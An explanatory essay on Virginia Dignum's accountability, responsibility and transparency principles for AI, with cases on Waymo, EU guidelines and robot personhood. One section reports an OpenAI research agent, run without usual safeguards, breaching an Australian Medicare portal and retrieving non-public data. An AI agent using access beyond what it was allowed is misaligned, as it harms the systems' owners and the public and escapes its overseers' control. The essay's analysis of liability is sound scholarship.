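# Virginia Dignum's ART principles: accountability, responsibility and transparency in AI

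## What the three principles say and whom they bind

The ART principles (accountability, responsibility and transparency) are a framework for responsible artificial intelligence (AI) that the computer scientist Virginia Dignum proposed in 2017. Dignum spent many years at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands working on multi-agent systems, in which several partly independent programs interact. She then took a chair at Umeå University in Sweden and in 2019 published a book on responsible AI, which Yorke-Smith (2020) reviewed.

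The principles grew out of a worry about control. AI systems had begun to decide and act without a person directing each step, and in *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum (2017) pointed out that a system that keeps adapting to its surroundings can produce consequences nobody can direct or predict. Many parties also contribute to each decision. Dignum called the links from a system's decision back to its user, owner, manufacturer, developer and everyone else who contributed to it a "chain of responsibility", and observed that this chain was getting longer. Three months later, in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the journal of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications), Dignum (2017) partly blamed engineering habits for the problem. Developers had pursued performance and produced black boxes, systems whose route from input to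 output nobody can follow, and hardly any concrete methods existed for designing AI responsibly.

Researchers often describe AI systems by three properties: autonomy (the system picks its own actions), interactivity (it communicates with people and other systems) and adaptability (it changes its behaviour as it learns). These properties describe what a machine can do, and Dignum offered ART as their complement, a statement of what society may ask in return. The wording of the principles links them to the properties. Accountability is owed to those the system interacts with, and transparency covers how it learns to adapt. Dignum (2019), in a talk also called *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, listed autonomy under responsibility.

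### Design for values

ART builds on an older method called design for values, or value-sensitive design. The method assumes that no design is free of values, so designers do better to state theirs openly than to leave them implicit in the product. Dignum took from it the values hierarchy, which has a value at the top, norms in the middle and technical requirements at the bottom. Designers adopt each requirement for the sake of a norm, and each norm for the sake of the value. Within a particular context, meeting the requirement counts as following the norm, and following the norm counts as honouring the value.

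*Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019), a paper that Dignum co-wrote, gives the example of a bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages, with fairness as the value. Fairness can apply in at least three ways: between the bank and the customer, between one customer and another, and between this year's customers and next year's, since a bank should not change its policy overnight without warning. For fairness between bank and customer, one possible norm is that people who can afford a loan should get it, where "afford" means monthly payments below 30% of expected income. This norm leads almost mechanically to the requirement that the system must not refuse an application as unaffordable when the payments are below that limit. The system may still lend to someone above the limit, such as a very high earner with plenty left over after the monthly payment, because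 the norm forbids only one kind of refusal.

An auditor can check this requirement by comparing applications with decisions, without examining the software's internal workings. So the same check works on hand-written rules and on a neural network.

Fairness between customers is harder. Aler Tubella and colleagues suggested that two people in the same five-year age bracket, with incomes within $100 a month of each other, should get the same answer on loans that differ by no more than $5,000. But somebody has to decide what makes two customers similar, and bias can enter there. Looking at expected income over ten years instead of two, for example, favors people with permanent jobs over people on temporary contracts. The check also takes more work, since it needs the records of many applicants. Fairness can also conflict with privacy. A bank could judge the risk better if it knew that a couple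 was expecting a child and planned to work part-time, but the couple may reasonably consider that private. One compromise would require customers to tell the bank whatever they tell the tax agency and nothing more.

Aler Tubella and colleagues wanted the bank to write down its interpretation where others could dispute it, but they did not defend any of these particular numbers. Making the interpretation open to dispute is what connects their method with ART. A customer can hold a bank to "under 30% of income" much more easily than to "fair". An explicit norm can still be a bad one, though, and writing it down does not settle who had the right to choose it.

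### The three definitions

The fullest early definitions are in the ITU journal paper. It defines accountability as the need to explain and justify decisions and actions to partners, users and others who deal with the system. Dignum required that the decision be derivable from the algorithms that produced it, and that the system contain some representation of the moral values and social norms that hold where it operates. A customer whose mortgage application failed would then learn which figures went into the calculation, which norm the decision applied and which value that norm was supposed to serve. In ITU's *Bringing A.R.T. to A.I*, an undated web article, Dignum also associated accountability with liability, the legal duty to make good a harm. This strengthens the principle, because an explanation without consequences is a fairly weak form of accountability.

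In the same ITU article, responsibility covers people's role in building, selling and using AI. In the early papers, it also refers to the AI systems' own ability to answer for their decisions and identify errors or unexpected results. In practice, the principle requires ways to trace a decision along the chain of responsibility to the data behind it and the people whose actions shaped it.

Transparency is the need to describe, inspect and reproduce the mechanisms through which a system decides and learns, and it also covers the governance of the data the system uses or creates. Reproduction is the most demanding requirement, because someone who wants to repeat a result needs the data as well as the code, and needs to know where the data came from and how they have changed since. By 2019 Dignum had extended transparency to choices and decisions, so publishing an algorithm would meet only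 part of the principle.

Satisfying one principle does not guarantee that the others are satisfied. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, a survey of how different disciplines understand accountability, Cranefield and Oren (2026) report a distinction from research on public institutions. An institution may release information without having to answer questions about it. If it must also answer them, it is accountable in a soft sense. Full, or hard, accountability requires that somebody can impose sanctions or compensation.

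Of the three principles, people most often confuse accountability and responsibility, and the literature does little to clarify them. Cranefield and Oren mention philosophers who each list nine senses of "responsibility". One of their examples shows how the two words differ. Two strangers meet on a bus because a third passenger did not take the empty seat between them, and they later marry. The third passenger is in a sense responsible for the marriage, but nobody will ask that passenger to account for it.

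*The ART Principles*, a set of slides for a University of Edinburgh course that still teaches the framework, includes the case of Air Canada. In a lawsuit over information from its chatbot, the airline argued unsuccessfully that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Although the chatbot had produced the words, responsibility, in Dignum's later sense, lay with the people who built it, put it on the website and were supposed to check it. Accountability fell on the company, which had to explain itself and bear the consequences.

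### The wordings from 2017 to 2019

Dignum's earlier work did not divide the principles this clearly. *Responsible Autonomy*, dated 9 June 2017, defined responsibility as "being in charge, or being the cause behind whether something succeeds or fails". Dignum concluded that, by this definition, a machine can be responsible. A learning algorithm that cannot explain its decision is not accountable for it, but can be called the "directly responsible entity" because it can be identified as the cause. Dignum contrasted this with chief executives who have claimed to be accountable for their companies' decisions but not responsible for fraud. A table in the same paper even assigned accountability to one class of machines.

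Yet the paper's conclusion describes AI systems as artefacts "fully under the control and responsibility of their owners or users". The two statements are consistent only if "responsibility" means causing something in one and having to answer for it in the other. Dignum does not point out this change in meaning, though the paper calls for researchers to work out what responsibility means when they apply the word to machines.

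In the same week, Dignum spoke at the AI for Good Global Summit, which the ITU and the XPRIZE Foundation organised. Delft Design for Values Institute's *Three Principles on Which AI Development Should Be Based* (2017) quotes the talk: "systems should be accountable", while "people hold responsibility for systems". For a learning machine that cannot explain itself, this is nearly the reverse of the paper, which treated the machine as responsible but not accountable. The terms were probably still loosely defined, since it seems unlikely that Dignum held two opposed theories in one week.

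The ITU journal paper of September 2017 defines responsibility as both a role of people and a capability of systems. Dignum makes a strong claim about the capability of systems, writing that "no system can be truly intelligent if it cannot understand responsibility". The paper also asks who is to blame when a self-driving car harms a pedestrian. The candidates are the builder of the hardware, the builder of the software, the authorities who allowed the car on the road, the owner who personalised its settings, and the car itself, "because its behavior is based on its own learning". But the closing remarks again describe AI systems as tools under the responsibility of their owners or users.

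Dignum asked the same question in the undated ITU article, which must predate May 2018 because it announces a conference that month as upcoming. This time Dignum left the car off the list of candidates, writing that it "is not accountable, it is an artefact" and that it represents all the people on the list. But the article's definition of responsibility still includes the capability of AI systems to answer for their decisions.

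The car appears on the list again in the Delft Design for Values Institute's *The ART of AI Design*, an article Dignum published in March 2018 that repeats the September definitions almost word for word. Dignum probably reused an older text. Whatever the reason, the texts don't form a steady progression, and the ITU article can't be identified as the point when the view changed.

Dignum's book *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is much firmer about who is responsible. By the second page, its section on ART, in the chapter "Taking Responsibility", states that "responsibility can never lie with the AI system". The book lists those who might be responsible for a parole decision, a medical diagnosis or a refused mortgage, and includes no machines. It names the developer of the algorithm, the providers of the data, the manufacturers of the sensors, the legislator who authorised the use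 and the user who accepted the result. Responsible AI, in a line that Yorke-Smith quotes, is "not about the characteristics of AI systems, but about our own role".

Dignum still places demands on the machine, however. Her book has a chapter on whether AI systems can be ethical, with a section on designing artificial moral agents, which weigh moral reasons in their decisions and can explain those decisions in moral terms. She also describes responsible AI there as a code of behaviour for AI systems, though "most importantly, for us". Teaching slides from the University of Edinburgh divide the principles in a similar way. Under accountability, the system explains and justifies its decision to users, while responsibility concerns the whole socio-technical system, which includes the technology and the people and institutions around it. Even when a machine has to produce the explanation, people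 must make sure it can, and they answer for the result.

### Why the machine cannot be responsible

The book contains more than one argument for this position, and some are stronger than others. The shortest is that an AI system is an artefact, a tool that people build for a purpose, and an artefact cannot be a responsible actor. On its own, this comes close to assuming the conclusion. How a thing came to exist does not obviously determine what it can do. If responsibility depends on abilities such as understanding reasons and acting on them, the argument also needs a reason why no artefact could ever have those abilities.

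Dignum's reason for denying machines moral standing partly answers this. In a passage quoted by Yorke-Smith, Dignum held that no intelligent artefact, however advanced, is autonomous "in the original philosophical sense". Engineers call a system autonomous when it acts without step-by-step control, but philosophers have usually meant something stronger, the capacity to govern oneself by ends or laws of one's own. A machine pursues a purpose that people gave it, so on this view it cannot have the same moral standing as a human being or inherit human dignity. Moral standing concerns what others owe to a being, while responsibility concerns what that being must answer for, but a lack of self-government would count against both. Because Dignum's claim covers any artefact, however advanced, it treats the absence of real autonomy as permanent. A critic who regards that absence as a fact about present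 technology will accept the conclusion only for now.

The legal argument does not depend on a theory of autonomy. In 2017 the European Parliament raised the possibility of some form of legal personhood for AI systems, an idea Dignum dismissed as closer to science fiction than to scientific truth. AI systems operate on behalf of companies or people, which already have legal personhood in many countries, so courts there can hold them responsible without recognising a new kind of legal person. This seems the strongest of the arguments, but it depends on an unbroken chain of responsibility from the system's behaviour to some company or person. Dignum asked for such chains even where designers cannot anticipate the behaviour, and conceded that distributing responsibility correctly along them is not simple.

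Dignum's position on who must ultimately answer for a decision hardly changed between 2017 and 2019. The first paper already extended the chain of responsibility from users and owners to manufacturers, developers and everyone else who contributed to the decision. The book keeps all of them and explicitly names some others, such as legislators and educators, which is a change of emphasis. It also usefully tidies the vocabulary, so that a machine that merely causes a harm no longer counts as responsible for it. Dignum's view did change on whether the machine itself could ever be answerable. In June 2017 Dignum was working on a formal account of the ART concepts as a way to explore legal personhood for autonomous systems, and as late as March 2018 the car was still a candidate for blame. The book rules out both legal personhood and blame for machines.

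## Who answers when a machine acts on its own: a self-driving car and a data breach

Dignum listed several parties who might be to blame when a self-driving car harms a pedestrian, from the car's builders to its owner, but did not rank them. Who is most to blame depends a good deal on how the car reached its decision. *Responsible Autonomy*, the June 2017 paper, describes four ways designers can set up how the car decides.

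### Four ways of deciding

Under human control, a person makes the decision. This ranges from an autopilot, where the car drives and the person supervises, to a "guardian angel", where the person drives and the car supervises. Dignum adds that the person must have enough information when they step in. This condition is crucial in the pedestrian's case because if the car hands over to the driver one second before the impact, the driver is only nominally in control, and blame shifts back towards whoever designed the warning.

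Regulation builds the decision into the road infrastructure. On a smart highway, the infrastructure controls the vehicles and makes deviation impossible, so cars never face a moral dilemma and people can do the moral reasoning in advance. After an accident, the first candidate to answer for it would be the authority that runs the road. This approach is plausible for a closed motorway but much less so for a street where people can step off the kerb anywhere.

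An artificial moral agent weighs moral reasons itself. Its software might use deontic logic, a formal logic of obligation and permission, or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Its decision depends on which values it ranks highest. In Dignum's illustration, a car that ranks hedonism highest will tend to protect its passenger, while one that ranks benevolence highest may protect pedestrians. She also cites research in which people chose differently from the public's position than from the car owner's. The owner who adjusted the settings is therefore a serious candidate for responsibility, along with the company that offered such a setting.

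The last option is random choice. If both courses of action are wrong, the car picks one at random and nobody deliberately chooses between them.

Dignum's table shows where each principle falls. It has no row for random choice, so the last row below comes from the paper's text.

| Way of deciding | Accountability | Responsibility | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | the user | the user | the user |
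| Regulation | institutions | institutions | the system, by requirement |
| Artificial moral agent | the system, by explanation | the system, by deliberation | the system, by requirement |
| Random choice | nobody | nobody | not stated |

Some of these entries are hard to accept. A driver cannot supply transparency about software that somebody else wrote, and under the same table the system must show its internal state in a form the user can understand. The entries for random choice are even odder, because a manufacturer that builds cars to choose at random has made a deliberate decision, and the pedestrian's family could reasonably ask the manufacturer to defend it.

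The text and the table also conflict: the text describes the algorithmic approach as "not accountable but responsible", while the table makes the artificial moral agent accountable by explanation. The two can be partly reconciled if the text is about opaque learning algorithms and the table is about an agent that meets all the paper's requirements, including explaining itself. On that reading, a car that swerves is the cause of the accident in either case, but it is accountable only if it can report which value it put first.

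But the paper defines accountability as answerability, blameworthiness and liability, and an explanation supplies only answerability. The table therefore leaves liability with the system, even though a car that explains its actions perfectly still can't pay the pedestrian's hospital bill. Dignum's later position that only people can be responsible solves this by putting people back in that row, but it doesn't specify which people.

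### California's order against Waymo

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis on public roads. The cars steer themselves, so there is no driver to blame. In November 2026 California had to decide who should answer for what these cars did.

Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. That article and Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) both describe a second incident, in which a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from freeways, effective 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the department did so because of "recurring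 incursions" into construction zones where people were working. Similar incidents on 18 May had already led to restrictions and corrective actions, so by November it was hard to call the behaviour unforeseeable.

*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (MyNewsLA, 2026) reports that the DMV imposed the ban through Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Because a permit identifies the responsible party in advance, the department could establish fairly simply who answers, without having to find the engineer whose code had failed or decide whether anyone had meant harm. The ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action, so the company has to explain itself as well as bear a penalty, which in ART's terms is accountability with consequences. Waymo replied that the incidents near the construction site had caused no injuries or collisions, and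 it restricted its freeway driving in other markets while it evaluated its performance.

This case is also easier than Dignum's pedestrian example because no one was injured. The DMV had to decide whether the cars could keep using freeways, but it did not have to divide blame among hardware makers, programmers and managers, or set compensation. Dignum's list of those who might be responsible also includes the authority that let the car onto the road, which here is the DMV. It had allowed Waymo's cars onto the freeways and continued to allow them there after the incidents in May. Under ART, the department would have to justify that decision too.

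### The Medicare breach

The second case involves an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little human direction. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. On 19 June 2026 it breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information.

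Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

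The government learned of the breach 83 days after it happened. OpenAI knew about it for at least the last 29 of those days, and the machine's autonomy can't explain that part of the delay.

People could trace responsibility fairly easily to both OpenAI and the government. OpenAI had built the agent, set its task and given it access to the internet, and the government had left a vulnerable portal online. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that officials told departments to urgently review the security of their outdated systems, which suggests that the government saw some of the problem as its own.

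Making somebody bear the consequences was harder. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said that Australia should prosecute OpenAI and that the company's officers should be held accountable. In the same article, the lawyer Blaine Hattie explained that a prosecution might fail because an agent has no legal personality and so cannot have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would need to prove the required fault on the part of the person or company that deployed the agent, even if it did something they neither directed nor foresaw. Hattie expected this to be very difficult. OpenAI said that its models had taken "actions we did not intend".

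The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet opened a review on 24 September, and its *Terms of Reference* covered whether existing offences, liabilities and penalties were sufficient. On 10 November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator, which ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes as a response to the breach. The regulator could impose significant penalties, for instance on companies that do not report cyber incidents quickly. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply to a company responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct, if the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer a reporter who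 asked whether OpenAI had escaped criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law.

OpenAI had given an explanation and faced a good deal of public criticism, but the government had not announced a penalty. Waymo lost its access to freeways within a week of the construction-site incident, although its cars had taken nothing and hurt nobody. California could restrict Waymo's permit, while Australian prosecutors would have had to prove a state of mind. This legal difference probably explains the outcomes, and how autonomous the two systems were probably had little to do with them.

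### The responsibility gap

Hattie's difficulty is a legal relative of an argument that philosophers have discussed since 2004, when Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which applies the argument to AI agents and criminal law, presents lack of control as its core. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for a machine's behaviour only if that person could control or predict it.
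2. Some machines learn and adapt in ways that neither their makers nor their operators can fully control or predict.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either, since it lacks legal personhood, intent or the necessary capacity.
4. So when such a machine causes harm that nobody could control or predict, it is not fair to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either ban these machines or live with the gap. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a paper on governing groups of people and AI agents, Robert Sparrow extended the argument to lethal autonomous weapons in 2007. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that an AI agent's behaviour may come from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, text the model generated, its tools, and other agents. With so many contributors, it is hard to blame any one of them.

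*COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance in the US and UK* (2020) discusses responsibility for AI alongside its main subject. It contrasts Dignum's demand that developers take responsibility for every step with David Gunkel's doubt that this is workable, since self-learning systems may be too complex and unpredictable.

Some replies reject the third premise, that the machine cannot be responsible. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes Bernd Stahl's proposal to treat machines as "quasi-responsible" where this would serve some of the social purposes of moral responsibility. Others propose that people and machines share responsibility. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) mentions the precedent of corporations, which the law holds responsible for damage even though they are not human. Unlike a machine, however, a corporation has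 assets to pay with and directors who worry about fines, which weakens the precedent. Critics also object that punishing an AI system is meaningless because it cannot suffer or carry guilt.

A more conservative reply is to challenge the second premise by keeping people in control. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that designers should build the whole system of people and technology for "meaningful human control". *The Start Button Problem* (2025) reports that neither this solution nor the rival one, based on making systems explainable, has won much consensus. A person who must supervise every step also gives up much of the benefit of automation.

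Those who deny that there is a serious gap, sometimes called deflationists, think existing institutions can handle the remaining uncertainty. In effect, they reject the first premise. They have a point. Many legal systems make a dog's owner pay for a bite that the owner did not foresee, and few people find this philosophically troubling. Waymo's permits work in a similar way. A state can allow the machine on condition that somebody accepts responsibility beforehand, an option that Matthias's choice between a ban and a gap leaves out.

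ART belongs mostly with this last group. Its chain of responsibility links people to a decision because they contributed to it, whether or not they could have predicted the result. OpenAI could therefore be responsible for running an agent without the usual safeguards even if it did not foresee this particular breach. Walsh similarly said that the company could have disconnected the computer from the internet. Unpredictability can even count against a developer, since it is a reason to be more careful about where the system runs.

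This answers the objection better for some kinds of responsibility than for others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguished four responsibility gaps. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain to one another why something happened, and in a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from officials and institutions. The fourth, a gap in active responsibility, arises when the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm. ART can help with the last three because it requires explanations and records, and because contributors are told in advance that they will have to answer for their part.

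ART does much less to settle culpability. Suppose that everyone who built the car took reasonable care and it still killed the pedestrian. ART can identify who must explain the death and who must pay, but it cannot make any of them guilty. John Danaher has called the criminal-law version of this a "retribution gap", in which people want somebody to punish but nobody deserves punishment. Whether this is a defect is debatable, because if nobody did anything wrong, there may simply be no culprit. Under Australia's suggested offence, a court would examine whether the company took reasonable steps to decide whether it was at fault, and a careful company would go unpunished.

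ART is also poorly suited to a machine without an owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats this as the most difficult case and suggests that ways of holding the AI itself accountable would be useful when no owner can be found. Dignum's chain would lead to nobody, or to nobody within reach. Neither of the 2026 cases had this problem, since Waymo and OpenAI were easy to find. At most, ART can provide a rule against releasing such a system, which won't help once someone has released one.

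### Agents that give and demand accounts

In April 2026 Cranefield and Oren asked what it would take for software agents to participate in accountability, giving accounts of their own actions and demanding them from other agents, including people. Most work on accountability treats software only as the thing under scrutiny. Their proposal looks like the reverse of Dignum's mature position.

The three-phase model of accountability is borrowed from research on public administration. First, the agent reports what it did. The party that asked for the account then questions the agent. Finally, that party reaches a judgment and may impose a remedy, such as a correction, compensation, a sanction or measures to prevent a repetition. An agent would have to prepare for this before it acts, for example by choosing a plan that keeps good records.

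Their example is a fictional earthquake. A robot carrying supplies gives way to a rescue robot, takes another route and meets an obstacle not on its map. The supplies arrive hours late and the condition of the wounded worsens. When the human operator asks why the robot did not request a new aerial survey, it replies that for a mission of sufficient priority it may request one only if the map is at least a day old. The map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour, sends a drone with the urgent supplies, and postpones maintenance so that the mapping drones can fly more often. A few days later several of those drones stop working. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the operator had not consulted a maintenance technician.

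The example is invented, so it is no evidence that real agents would give accurate accounts. The operator largely trusts what the robots report, whereas a real operator would need independent logs to check it. But the story shows the proposal and ART working together. The robot's account reveals a bad rule, a person changes the rule, and another person has to answer for the side effects, with no suggestion that the robot should compensate the wounded.

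Cranefield and Oren's work partly continues *Responsible Autonomy*, whose table already made a system accountable by explanation, but their agents could also face sanctions. They expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it is accountable, to avoid a penalty. This works for software only if a designer has built the agent to treat the penalty as something to avoid. The penalty is a way to control the agent, and it does not give the injured party what they would get from a company that pays damages or a manager who loses a job.

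The two approaches would conflict if a company offered its agent's account in place of its own. They could also diverge in the open systems that interest Cranefield and Oren, where agents belong to different organisations. If one firm's agent wrongly penalised another's, a person or company would still have to answer for that judgment under ART, but Cranefield and Oren deliberately leave aside how organisations account for the AI they develop and deploy. Otherwise, their proposal supplements ART by improving the information at the start of the chain. If OpenAI's agent had reliably reported its own conduct in June, the company might have learned of the Medicare breach that day instead of up to 54 days later, though people at OpenAI would still have been responsible for telling Australia.

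## The European Union's ethics guidelines and AI law

Dignum co-wrote the AI4People framework (2018), a set of principles and recommendations for European policy on ethical AI, with twelve others. She also sat on the High-Level Expert Group on AI. The European Commission set up this group in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and policy recommendations, as its coordinator Smuha (2019) explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group published a draft of the guidelines that December and the final version on 8 April 2019. Dignum founded the organisation ALLAI with Catelijne Muller and Aimee van Wynsberghe, and the three said in its press release, *EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI presented at the EU Digital Day*, that they were proud to have contributed.

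The group had 52 members, so Dignum's membership alone doesn't show that ART shaped the guidelines. The wording of the draft is better evidence.

### Traces of ART in the draft

In the March 2018 article for the Delft Design for Values Institute, Dignum asked for methods to manage data, "their provenance and their dynamics", and defined transparency with the words "describe, inspect and reproduce the mechanisms through which AI systems make decisions". Nine months later, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) repeated that wording exactly to define explainability, which it treats as a form of transparency. The draft's definition also mentions the "provenance and dynamics" of the data, and the passage does not credit Dignum.

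A second passage matches almost as closely. Dignum had written that education should "make people aware that they can participate in shaping the societal development" of AI, and the same clause appears in the draft's paragraph on education. Two shared phrases are hard to explain unless someone in the group was working from Dignum's text, most likely Dignum herself.

This is good evidence that ART supplied some of the draft's sentences, but much weaker evidence that it supplied the structure. The draft starts from fundamental rights and the five principles of AI4People: beneficence, non-maleficence, human autonomy, justice and explicability. AI4People took the first four from medical ethics and added explicability. In AI4People, explicability covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works, so accountability could have entered the draft without ART.

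Any trace of design for values in the guidelines could have come from Jeroen van den Hoven, scientific director of the Delft Design for Values Institute, as easily as from Dignum. According to the institute's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), van den Hoven was rapporteur for a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission's president. The institute described that statement as the cornerstone of the coming guidelines.

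The draft received more than 500 comments, and the group cut the draft's ten requirements to seven. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a summary of the final text, describes transparency quite differently from Dignum. It mentions traceability, explanations suited to the person receiving them, and openness about business models.

Researchers have cited ART more openly. *AI Ethics in Industry* (2019) sets out a framework for studying software developers. It takes its main concepts from Dignum and presents them alongside the EU guidelines. Cranefield and Oren also quote Dignum's definitions.

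### Seven requirements and three principles

The final guidelines cover a good deal more ground than ART.

| Requirement in the guidelines | Nearest part of ART | What ART lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Responsibility, which keeps people answerable | A duty to have a person oversee the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Transparency, for reproducible results | Security, accuracy and a fallback plan |
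| Privacy and data governance | Transparency, for data governance | Privacy |
| Transparency | Transparency | A duty to tell people they are dealing with AI |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | None | The whole requirement |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | The whole requirement |
| Accountability | Accountability and responsibility | Explicit provision for audits and accessible redress |

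The guidelines have no separate heading for responsibility. The group placed it under accountability, which requires mechanisms "to ensure responsibility and accountability for AI systems and their outcomes", as PANELFIT's *Accountability* quotes. This mostly removes the distinction between the two concepts that Dignum took two years to clarify. The practical loss may be small, since the guidelines still call for somebody to answer for AI systems, but a company that reads only the headings could easily treat accountability as record-keeping.

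The draft was more specific than ART about remedies. The group suggested that the right response depends on the harm. If a system misreads a medical claim and wrongly refuses to reimburse it, money may be enough, but a victim of discrimination may need an explanation and an apology at least as much. The group's options ranged from no-fault insurance to reconciliation without payment. ART establishes that somebody owes an account and may owe compensation, but it gives little help in choosing between the two.

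The most important omission from ART is fairness, although Dignum did address the subject. The March 2018 definition of responsibility mentions linking a system's decisions to "the fair use of data", and the mortgage example in the earlier work on design for values is entirely about fairness. ART also omits privacy, but at the 2017 summit where Dignum presented ART, she called for regulation that would make designers take values like privacy into account (Delft Design for Values Institute, 2017). In this scheme, fairness and privacy are values that designers put at the top of the hierarchy, while ART describes how to hold people to whichever values they have chosen.

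That division of labour is defensible, but a bank could satisfy all three principles and still treat customers unfairly. It could adopt a norm that excludes people on temporary contracts, explain every refusal accurately, publish the norm and name the manager who approved it. People could at least see the norm and object to it, but an objection has no force unless the bank must meet some standard of fairness. The EU guidelines outline such a standard. They do not settle which of the several kinds of fairness a bank should honour, so the standard still needs the kind of interpretation that design for values describes.

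### A vocabulary that ART shared

Accountability and transparency were already common terms when Dignum chose them for ART. Researchers had been holding workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning since 2014, and in January 2017 the US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, published a statement on algorithmic transparency and accountability. Dignum presented ART that June. If a later document pairs the two terms, they could have come from any of these sources. Dignum's choice of responsibility where the workshops had fairness is more distinctive, but the EU guidelines have a heading for fairness and none for responsibility.

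Two of ART's terms, transparency and responsibility, were common in the 84 sets of AI principles and guidelines that Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) analysed, which came from companies, governments and other bodies. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. ART omits justice and fairness, the second most common principle.

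The survey can't measure ART's influence. Jobin and colleagues put responsibility, accountability, liability and "acting with integrity" into a single category, so their count of 60 documents doesn't show how many separated responsibility from accountability as Dignum did. The survey also counts agreement among documents that were not fully independent. Dignum helped write two of the 84, AI4People and the expert group's guidelines, and Vayena, who co-wrote the survey, also co-wrote AI4People.

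The documents also used the same words to mean different things. Jobin and colleagues found that they rarely defined responsibility or accountability. Some assigned them to developers, others to designers, institutions or industry. The documents also disagreed about whether an AI system should be accountable as a human is, or whether only humans could ultimately be responsible. Dignum's mature position was therefore still disputed in 2019, although "responsible AI" was by then a common phrase. By 2022 Dignum was counting more than 600 policy recommendations, guidelines and strategy reports on AI, and made much the same complaint, that organisations agreed principles mattered but applied them very differently.

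### Electronic persons

The European Parliament had already taken up the dispute over whether a machine could be responsible. In February 2017 it asked the Commission to consider several ways of dealing with damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. One long-term option was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for compensating for the damage they cause.

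Giving robots legal personhood has some logic. Companies are legal persons too, and a victim could be paid from money set aside in the robot's name without anyone having to prove which engineer was at fault. But an insurance policy or a fund can do this without making the robot a person. Legal personhood also adds a party to sue, which might shield the manufacturer.

In May 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, rejected any legal status for robots. It argued that moving liability to the machine would create a moral hazard by giving makers and users less reason to take care. Muller, who later founded ALLAI with Dignum, wrote the committee's opinion. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in law, robotics and ethics sent the Commission an open letter against electronic personhood, arguing that the proposal overestimated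 what robots could do.

Dignum did not always oppose legal personhood for machines. In the June 2017 paper, she took an interest in the idea and mentioned Parliament's discussion without criticising it. By March 2018 she had cited the committee's opinion among initiatives on responsible AI. In June 2019 the expert group, of which she was a member, urged policymakers not to give AI systems or robots legal personality. She took the same view in her book later that year.

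In a footnote to its draft ethics guidelines, the High-Level Expert Group on AI warned that artificial moral agents could conflict with keeping responsibility and accountability "in the hands of humans". In another footnote, it sorted AI systems into five levels of autonomy. It assigned responsibility to the developer at the lowest two levels, where the developer has hard-coded the system's basic assumptions. It did not say who would be responsible at the three higher levels, but suggested that some legal framework seemed necessary for the highest.

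Parliament later dropped the idea. Its October 2020 proposals on civil liability treated AI systems as having no legal personality, and the law that followed put every duty on a person or an organisation.

### What the AI Act requires of a mortgage lender

The EU published its AI Act in July 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI and regulates others according to risk. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which under Annex III include those that assess whether a person is creditworthy. An AI system that a bank uses to decide on mortgages would usually count as high-risk.

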